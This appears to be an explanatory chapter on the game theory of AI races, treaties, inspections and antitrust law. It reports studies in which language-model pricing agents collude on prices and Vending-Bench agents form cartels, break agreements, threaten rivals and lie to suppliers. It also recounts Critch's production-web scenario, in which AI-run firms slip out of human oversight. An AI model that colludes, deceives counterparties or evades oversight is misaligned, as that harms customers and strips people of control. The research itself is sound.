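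In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms slow down and speed up while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger depends on how far the leading firm is past the safety line, the limit of what safety research can handle, so a pause does not end the danger until the line catches up. Under the strategy they call pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, a leader stops some distance past the safety line, and firms that are both at the line advance with it. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium; at intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are; and at high risk, only pacing is.

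For example, suppose two firms progressing equally at full speed would each see profits grow by 4% a year, and safety research moves at half that speed. Pacing progress to match safety research then lowers each firm's growth by 2 percentage points a year, so both do better by pacing than by racing if they would give up more than that to avoid the risk. But each could still gain by pulling ahead of the other, so the risk may have to be higher before pacing is an equilibrium.

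In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the benefit of a common rule during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, but not to slow down, lowers the chance only to 53.6%.

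The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The results therefore show how much a common rule could help if the scenario were right, but they are not evidence that the scenario is right.

Two of Gan's other findings depend less on the exact numbers. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, publication is delayed, and it would also help labs in countries that had not joined any agreement.

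How governments see the game may depend on how large they think the risk is. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a government that treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma could cause the race it fears. People may also respond badly to falling behind in a race they could have avoided. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a two-player laboratory game turned to unsafe development.

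### A treaty that holds without a court

The economist Scott Barrett worked out how large an environmental treaty can be when no one can force a state to join or stay. His reasoning also applies to the precaution game, in which a precaution costs a firm 3 and gives 1 to each of the five firms. Suppose the firms first decide whether to sign. The signers then act as a group and comply only if they gain from it, while the other firms always defect.

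| Number of signers | Each signer's payoff if all signers comply | Do they comply? | Outsider's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | −1 | No | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | No | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | Yes | 4 |
| **5** | 2 | Yes | (no outsiders) |

A treaty with four signers is stable. If one left, the other three would earn nothing by complying, so they would disband, and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 1. The fifth firm does better by staying out, as it did with the contract. A treaty signed by all five wouldn't last, because any one of them could leave, count on the other four to continue, and get 4.

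Each of the five firms would like to be the one that doesn't sign. If they decide separately and use the same strategy, each signs with probability 2/3, and the treaty gets the four signers it needs only 46% of the time. Each firm gets about 0.8 on average, half the average under a treaty that is certain to have four signers.

In Barrett's approach, stable treaties achieve the smallest share of the possible gains where cooperation would be worth most. If a precaution gave 2 to each of the five firms instead of 1, two signers would be enough to make complying profitable, so the stable treaty would shrink from four signers to two and produce 40% of the possible gains instead of 80%. Adding firms has a similar effect. With a hundred firms and the original numbers, the stable treaty still has four signers, but it produces only 4% of the possible gains.

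A clause that brings the treaty into force only if all five parties sign solves this problem, as it did for the contract, because a party that refuses gets 0 instead of 4. But if one party refuses anyway, perhaps because its legislature won't ratify, the other four each lose the 1 they could have had without the clause. If only one party is in doubt, the clause is worth the risk for the other four when that party is more than 50% likely to sign. For the clause to raise the expected total payoff of all five, that probability has to be more than 80%.

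The clause also has to be believable. After one refusal, the remaining four would gain by signing a new treaty without the clause, and a party that expects them to do so will refuse. States could instead give members something that outsiders lack, such as access to advanced chips. The benefit would have to be worth more than 2 to the fifth party.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports an experiment with real people in which a minimum-membership clause was "highly effective" when the best outcome needed every player to join. When the best outcome needed only some of them, players often blocked coalitions that would have profited them, possibly because they resented letting others free ride. Four AI developers might likewise turn down a pact that gave each of them a payoff of 1 and a rival that stayed out a payoff of 4.

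### What inspectors would need to see

All of these treaties assume that signers can tell who complies. A pact to slow AI development has to limit something that inspectors can measure, but the capability of the strongest models, which matters most, is hard to observe because a developer can use a new model internally long before releasing it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

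Computing power is easier to count, but Gan points out that the same chips can be used to serve customers, do safety research or train a stronger model. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were running as well as how many there were. They would also need access to chips abroad, because a count of the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies use remotely. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers.

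Small breaches could matter a great deal. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a 69-month takeoff leaves about 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is almost a complete pause. A lab that secretly used 1% would finish in about 46 months. If inspectors checked 300 equally large computing jobs at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from this lab's secret research, provided they could recognise it. To find research in a data centre they didn't know about, they would need other evidence, such as records of chip purchases, unusual power use, or reports from employees.

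In ordinary repeated dealings, cheating must be detected within the time over which a party discounts future profits by half. Detection may need to be faster in an AI race, because the race can end. Once a cheat has a decisive lead, the others may no longer be able to punish it, however patient everyone is. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the gain in capability takes 15 months and the second half takes 3, and those last 3 months account for three-quarters of the danger. A breach that takes four months to discover might therefore be reversible at the beginning of the period but not near the end. Inspections should become more frequent as the models improve.

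Inspections also reveal information that states and developers want to keep secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. That is a reason to start developing inspection methods before a pact exists, while the stakes are lower.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

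Some proposals require neither trust nor access for inspectors. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an analogue of nuclear deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if the rival tried to gain dominance through AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's summary, threats to sabotage or destroy data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project has also outlined how this might work.

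Unlike a promise, the threat of sabotage changes payoffs directly, but it works only if the rival state finds the project in time. If a state's intelligence services have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project that takes 18 months, they have about a 60% chance of discovering it before it finishes. In the two-firm precaution game, where a cheat gains 2, sabotage would then have to reduce the cheat's payoff by at least 3.3 to offset that gain on average. Hiding the data centre or protecting it from attack would weaken the threat, so each side would have a reason to do both, and each would then know less about the other.

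A more serious objection is that a state might sabotage a rival by mistake. A nuclear attack is usually hard to miss, whereas training a forbidden model may look much like serving customers. If intelligence services wrongly conclude in 1% of months that a rival is cheating, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 45%. A state that acted on a false alarm would be attacking a rival that had kept its word, and the rival might retaliate with more than sabotage. A state that expected to fall behind could also use a doubtful warning to justify striking while it still could. Sabotage may be useful as a last resort if an agreement with inspections fails, but relying on it instead of such an agreement is dangerous.

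### The pledges and talks of 2026

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the World Economic Forum in January that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

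The old pledge was like a promise to take the precaution whatever the others do, which leaves a firm that complies alone with a payoff of −2. Making the pledge conditional was a reasonable response, but Anthropic's condition covers only part of what pacing requires. It resembles the rule that a leader should wait for a laggard, and omits the rule that firms that are level should hold back together. If every developer adopted this condition, none would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

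In September, Amodei went further and proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic also committed unilaterally to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

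The executives only stated their support, and none of them named a pace or a date. Such statements could help a good deal, but only if the executives believe the risk is high enough to make the race a stag hunt. The promise about evaluators is a better first step because a firm that keeps it loses little if a rival breaks its word, and it would make later promises easier to check.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of control, including internal controls on the models, a team that checks whether these work, and an outside auditor. Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the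 model, the Accord can lower risk by improving safety but doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn much less about its conduct unless the auditor, which the company pays, can publish its findings.

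In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they settled few terms. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

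Such a channel mainly makes either state less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. This benefit would be greater if the two states also relied on threats of sabotage. The channel doesn't make racing less attractive.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

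Days before the meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions are among the few measures in this contest that a government can enforce, because they bind companies under American law, but they are meant to keep the American lead.

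As of early December, the main commitments compared as follows.

| | Does it depend on what rivals do? | Can outsiders check it? | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pledge to pause** | Yes, on its lead over them | Hardly, since rivals' internal models are secret | None beyond its reputation |
| **Executives' support for pacing** | For some, yes | No, since nobody has set a pace | None |
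| **White House Accord** | No | Partly, through auditors | None |
| **US-China incident channel** | Yes, since both must report | Only once both have agreed on a threshold | None announced |
| **Human control of military AI** | Yes, as a mutual promise | TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no plan for monitoring | None announced |

A stronger agreement could, for example, have each developer promise to keep its capability research below a stated share of its computing power from a fixed date, if named rivals made the same promise and admitted the same inspectors. A developer would risk little by promising first, because its promise would bind it only once the others had joined. Developers in one country could put this in a contract, with deposits that a court could seize if they broke it, although an agreement among competitors to hold back their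 products might break antitrust law.

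## Preventing cooperation between firms from becoming a cartel

Rival firms may agree to hold back their products to make them safer, or to create scarcity so that they can charge more. Collusion is cooperation between sellers that raises their profits at their customers' expense, with or without an explicit agreement. It poses the same kind of social dilemma for sellers as useful cooperation does, so the same methods can sustain a cartel.

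### A cartel between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 10 a unit to make. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each firm chooses its own output, the equilibrium is 30 units each at a price of 40, and each firm earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900. If they act as one seller, they do best by selling 22.5 units each at 55, and each earns 1,012.5.

Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5. Customers lose 787.5, while the two firms together gain only 225. Nobody gets the other 562.5, because customers no longer buy 15 units that they valued at more than the cost of making them.

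Either firm can gain by cheating. If the other sells 22.5 units, a firm's best output is 33.75, which lowers the price to 43.75 and earns it about 1,139. If this ends the collusion for good, the cheating firm earns 900 in every later period instead of 1,012.5. Colluding is at least as good as cheating when 1,012.5/(1 − δ) is at least 1,139 + 900δ/(1 − δ), so the discount factor δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The threshold in the precaution game was 0.50, so firms patient enough to maintain a shared precaution will usually be patient enough for a cartel. Adding competitors makes a cartel harder to sustain, but the threshold rises only to 0.64 with five firms and 0.75 with ten.

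Contracts and mediators can also keep cartels stable. A contract with a penalty of 127 would be enough to stop either firm from cheating. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract, but a pricing service that both firms follow acts as a mediator and doesn't need a court.

Slow detection makes both kinds of cooperation harder. Collusion requires a δ of 0.81 if a firm can hide extra sales for three periods, and 0.90 if it can hide them for six. A designer can use this by making precautions easy for rivals to see and individual discounts hard to see. However, customers also need to compare prices, and a rival's software can read any price that customers can see on a public website.

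### Pricing algorithms before language models

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs could raise prices without instructions to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price brings, given the firms' recent prices. Each program usually picked the price with the best estimate and sometimes tried another at random. After hundreds of thousands of simulated periods, pairs of programs typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several periods.

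Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often and how fast each station changed its prices. Margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted the software, but only if they had a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An early version of the study put that rise at 28% and found that it took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn.

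The petrol study is the best evidence from a real market, but it relies on inferences about who used the software and has no data on what the programs were doing. Petrol is also easy to collude on, because it is much the same everywhere and German stations must report every price change to a public database.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in the same simulated market as Calvano's programs. Two agents, each running on GPT-4, set prices for 300 periods. They saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves. They couldn't talk to each other, and nobody told them the competitor was a computer. In this market, a product that costs 1 to make would sell for about 1.47 if each firm maximised its profit in a single round, and for about 1.92 if one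 owner controlled both firms.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both included the goal of maximising long-run profit. One repeated that goal, while the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both. They were substantially higher with the instructions that repeated the profit goal, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the most a monopolist could earn. An owner could therefore start something like a cartel with an innocent instruction to focus on profit.

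In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, when demand for the two products is unequal, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. Similar agents also colluded in simulated auctions.

Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026) announced a study by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann in which pairs of language models likewise settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to do so. Models may collude more openly when they can communicate. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a report on an online forum, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Each model was instructed to maximise profit and told it was purely a program for executing trades, which may have weakened any ethical reluctance to collude.

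### Cartels among AI-run vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs makes AI agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. In a series with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price the next day, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

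According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also offered its rivals discounted stock if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so only rivals could punish an agent that broke a promise.

Some newer models have not colluded in tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times but never did. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games between these models. All three still lied to suppliers, so a model that refuses to join a cartel isn't necessarily honest in other ways.

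Newer models have not steadily become less likely to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models did. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. An owner or regulator who has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume the next will behave the same way.

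### Three explanations for the high prices

The first explanation is that each seller keeps its price high because it has learned that rivals will punish a cut, as in the folk theorem. Fish and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had before. The agents also tended to follow each other's cuts and increases over several periods. But fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars, so fear of them is probably only part of the explanation.

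The sellers may also have tried too few prices. A program that rarely experiments may never discover that a price cut would be profitable, or may stop trying low prices after a few unlucky results. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin in which forcing programs to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. They also cite a study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who found that random losses can teach simulated traders to avoid aggressive trading even when it would be profitable.

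The sellers may also be taking advice from the same source. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that rely on the same language model, which has some built-in leaning towards high prices. If its recommendations follow that leaning exactly, full collusion emerges from almost any starting point. Retraining the model less often, on larger batches of data, can make collusion more likely to last, because a chance run of poor results from high prices is then less likely to change the model's leaning. Neither seller has to threaten the other or know that they both use the same model.

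An auditor can test whether high prices come from punishment or from too little exploration by forcing one seller to cut its price in a simulation. If other sellers retaliate and make the cut unprofitable, the cause is punishment. If the cut is profitable and the seller had never tried it, the cause is too little exploration. To test whether high prices come from the sellers' models sharing a source, the auditor can give one seller a model from another developer and see whether prices fall.

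### Whether the laboratory results carry over

Sceptics had good reasons to doubt that Q-learning programs would collude in practice. The programs take a long time to train, make expensive mistakes while learning, and are easy for a competitor to exploit. Language models avoid the first two problems because they are already trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that they can work in many different markets from plain-language instructions, so firms could plausibly use them. According to Fish and colleagues, airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, and markups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at others. The link with markups is a correlation, and firms with growing market power may also be the ones that invest in such tools.

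A better objection is that most experiments use identical or nearly identical sellers in a very simple market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises it and tests sellers that differ in a repeated pricing game. In the duopoly, if one firm has a δ of 0.45 and the other 0.80, equal shares don't work because the first firm would cheat. But if the impatient firm sold 24 units and the patient one sold 21, their thresholds would be about 0.38 and 0.76, so neither would cheat. Differences therefore make collusion harder without ruling it out, and firms that can't talk may struggle to find the right division.

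The vending results have other limits. Andon Labs acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that its findings are closer to individual observations than to a firm comparison of models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. Real markets have new entrants, changing costs and customers who complain, all of which make a cartel harder to sustain.

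AI sellers will probably sometimes keep prices high in markets with few firms, similar products and visible prices. There is much less reason to expect this across the whole economy. Human managers do it too. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut competitors. Better AI managers may simply be better at avoiding price wars.

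### Rules that reward price cuts

Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules under which an online marketplace shows a seller to more customers when it cuts its price, and lets it keep the better position for some time afterwards unless a rival offers a much lower price. Collusion depends on making a cheat worse off later. If the better position lets a cheat in the duopoly earn at least 1,012.5 in later periods instead of 900, the cartel will fail however patient the firms are. In the researchers' theoretical model, such rules could help customers even when sellers were infinitely patient. Their simulations with Q-learning programs suggested that the marketplace might have to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally.

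The rule reduces customers' choice because they see fewer products. It also gives the marketplace a lot of power over its sellers, and a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale doesn't always benefit from lower prices. The method can't help where customers buy directly from the firms.

### Limits on shared data and shared models

The US Justice Department used another remedy against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. Daniel Glad described the November 2025 settlement in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in May 2026 as head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement. RealPage can still sell its software, but it may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, can't report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. This remedy gives landlords worse information, and a landlord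 with many empty flats has a legitimate use for knowing what similar flats rent for this month.

These limits wouldn't have stopped the agents in the GPT-4 experiment, which used only public prices and their own results. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* similarly argues that current policy concentrates on data and may miss coordination through language. A regulator could also require competitors to use different models for pricing. That would help most where a shared model is the cause, but it would deny some sellers the best model, and different pricing agents have still colluded in experiments.

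### Audits of AI sellers

Auditors can rerun the same month many times with an AI seller, add a price cut, and watch how the agent responds, which they can't do with a human manager. They would have to use the firm's real instructions as well as its model, because a single sentence in them can change the price. Every change to the model or instructions would require another test, which could be too expensive for small sellers. The firm would also have to trust the auditor with its pricing strategy.

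An auditor should test what an AI agent does when a rival cuts its price, and treat the agent's stated reasons only as supporting evidence. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They found that even the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

### Published rules and penalties

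A regulator or marketplace could publish a list of things that AI sellers may not do, such as discussing future prices with a rival or offering a rival discounts for keeping its prices up. Both would show up in an agent's messages, and both happened in Vending-Bench Arena. A ban on responding to a rival's price would also cover silent collusion, but it would stop a firm from matching a competitor's price cut, which is how competition is supposed to work.

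Penalties can deter collusion even when they are too small to make it unprofitable. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-four chance each period of detecting the cartel and fine each firm 300. The expected fine is 75, less than the 112.5 that each firm gains from colluding. But it reduces the value of keeping the cartel going, which raises the δ needed to sustain it from 0.53 to 0.77. If a firm that cheats on the cartel and reports it pays no fine, the threshold rises further, to 0.84. A fine of more than 450 would make collusion unprofitable however patient the firms were.

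American prosecutors already offer inducements to both companies and individuals to report cartels. The first company to report one can avoid criminal conviction, and in January 2026 the Justice Department paid an individual $1 million for information about bid-rigging. Glad argues that AI will make such cases easier to investigate, because queries to a pricing model leave logs and more engineers and product managers know how the system works. That helps when people have arranged the collusion, but if two AI agents have each come to collude without such an arrangement, there may be no insider who knows. A high price alone is poor evidence, because it may only reflect high costs.

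### Collusion without an agreement

As of late 2026, silent collusion can escape both American and European competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two firms don't break it if they watch each other's prices and keep their own high without any understanding between them. The owners of the two GPT-4 sellers therefore probably wouldn't have broken any law by raising their prices.

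When competitors knowingly use a common system, prosecutors look for an agreement among the competitors themselves, in addition to each one's contract with the software supplier. Lawyers call this agreement a "rim". In 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing case over Yardi's rental software to proceed. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't shown an agreement among the hotels. Mondaq's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered algorithmic pricing tools* calls the law in this area "deeply unsettled".

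Glad suggested that a language model could also link competitors. By default, many AI providers train their models on what users type. If rival firms enter confidential data knowing that it will shape the advice the others receive, prosecutors may see an agreement. To judge intent, he would look at what people knew when they decided to rely on the system. He warned that blaming the model is no substitute for a compliance programme.

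In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. These include contacts in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even if they never promise anything. But the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, it ruled that parallel prices prove coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. The gap in European law is therefore narrower, but it still exists. In both systems, the authorities can at least block mergers that would make silent collusion more likely.

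### Whether the law obstructs safety agreements

Neither law has a general exemption for agreements made in the name of safety. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it prohibited its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers that agreed to release fewer models could expect courts to reject a safety defense for the same reason. In the United States, private plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses.

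European law is more open to such arguments. An agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. On this basis, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers in 1999 to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. The remaining machines cost more, but customers would recover the difference through lower electricity bills.

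In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement among German carmakers not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had used technical cooperation to cap a precaution, whereas a useful safety standard sets a minimum that any firm may exceed.

Competition law probably allows most useful cooperation between AI developers, such as reporting incidents, sharing test methods and agreeing on minimum precautions. The developers would have to avoid discussing prices, customer lists and release dates, which is easier if independent inspectors collect the data and report only who complies. Pledges to slow AI development carry the most legal risk, because they limit what the firms offer their customers. Even an offer to slow down if rivals do the same could attract regulators' attention, since the US Federal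 Trade Commission has acted against firms that merely invited competitors to collude.

Developers have safer ways to reach the same result. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because American antitrust law protects joint lobbying. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give them immunity, so signing a voluntary accord at the White House wouldn't protect a side agreement on release dates. The legal uncertainty is a much bigger problem for a pause than for shared inspections.

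### Who gains and who pays

The duopoly also provides an example of a useful agreement. Suppose each firm can take a precaution that adds 3 to its cost per unit and makes every unit that either firm sells worth 2.5 more to customers. A firm that takes it alone earns 831, while its rival earns 1,013. If both take it, each earns 940, and if neither does, each earns 900. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without an agreement neither firm takes the precaution. The firms could also add an output limit to their agreement, supposedly for safety.

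| | Profits of both firms | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| **Cartel** | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| **Agreement on the precaution** | 1,881 | 1,881 | 3,762 |
| **Precaution with a limit on output** | 2,116 | 1,058 | 3,174 |

The test is whether customers are better off with the agreement than without it, after paying any higher price. The precaution raises the price from 40 to 43.67, but customers still gain because each unit is worth 5 more to them, so looking at the price alone would be misleading. The designer should then apply the test to each term separately. The agreement in the last row contains a good precaution, but its output limit leaves customers worse off, and the precaution works without the limit.

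When nobody can measure the benefit to customers, a useful test is whether the firms would profit even if the precaution did nothing. Firms that agreed only to take a worthless precaution would earn 841 each, down from 900, so they have a reason to agree only if they believe the precaution works. If they also agreed to the output limit, they would earn 946 each even if the precaution were worthless. A pact to slow AI development could fail this test, because developers would save on computing and could keep selling their existing models for longer. They could make the pact more credible by spending the savings on safety research and letting an outside auditor check that prices don't rise.

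## When firms cooperate and people still lose

An agreement between firms can leave their customers better off and still harm people who buy nothing from them. Suppose the precaution in the five-firm game is a backup data centre. Each one costs its owner 3 and is worth 1 to every firm on the network, as before, but it also raises local residents' electricity bills by a total of 2.5. If all five firms build one, the firms gain a total of 10 and the residents lose 12.5. A contract or a mediator would enforce this plan as well as it would a harmless one.

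A levy of 2.5 on each data centre, paid to the residents, would turn each firm's gain of 2 into a loss of 0.5, so the firms would drop the plan. If each data centre caused harm of only 1, a levy of 1 would leave every firm with a gain of 1 and the residents no worse off. But the residents need a government that is willing and able to charge the levy. Some researchers fear that people could lose this kind of influence over the whole economy, even while firms trade peacefully and obey the law.

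### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about how this might happen. Technology companies release software that helps managers run a firm, and managers find that it can do almost all their work. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so most firms automate. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One firm develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

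For a while people live well, because the firms sell them many goods at very low prices. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without the payment records they need for audits. The firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. Nobody can win an antitrust case either, because courts look for harm to consumers and the goods are cheap. By the time people are sure that the firms have goals other than serving them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to live and machines don't.

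Critch also tells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that automate themselves while governments demand detailed reports, and it always ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its parts. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up, so the group still gets there. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to do so.

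In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because any firm or country that holds back loses ground to the others. Correcting or shutting down one AI system therefore wouldn't stop it. Critch concludes that preventing such processes is a mechanism design problem.

### Alignment or coordination?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want), asked in the comments where the resources would be lost. He argued that firms whose AI managers served their shareholders would also automate, trade with one another and produce as much as they could, but for the shareholders' benefit. Shareholders need food and clean water, so if these ran short, the AI managers would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. In his view, the story could happen only if the AI systems had stopped serving their owners, which would make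 it an ordinary failure of alignment.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first, a firm's AI manager meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the meetings, but they never reach an agreement. These boards are playing the precaution game, with the meetings as the precaution and human control of the economy as the shared benefit.

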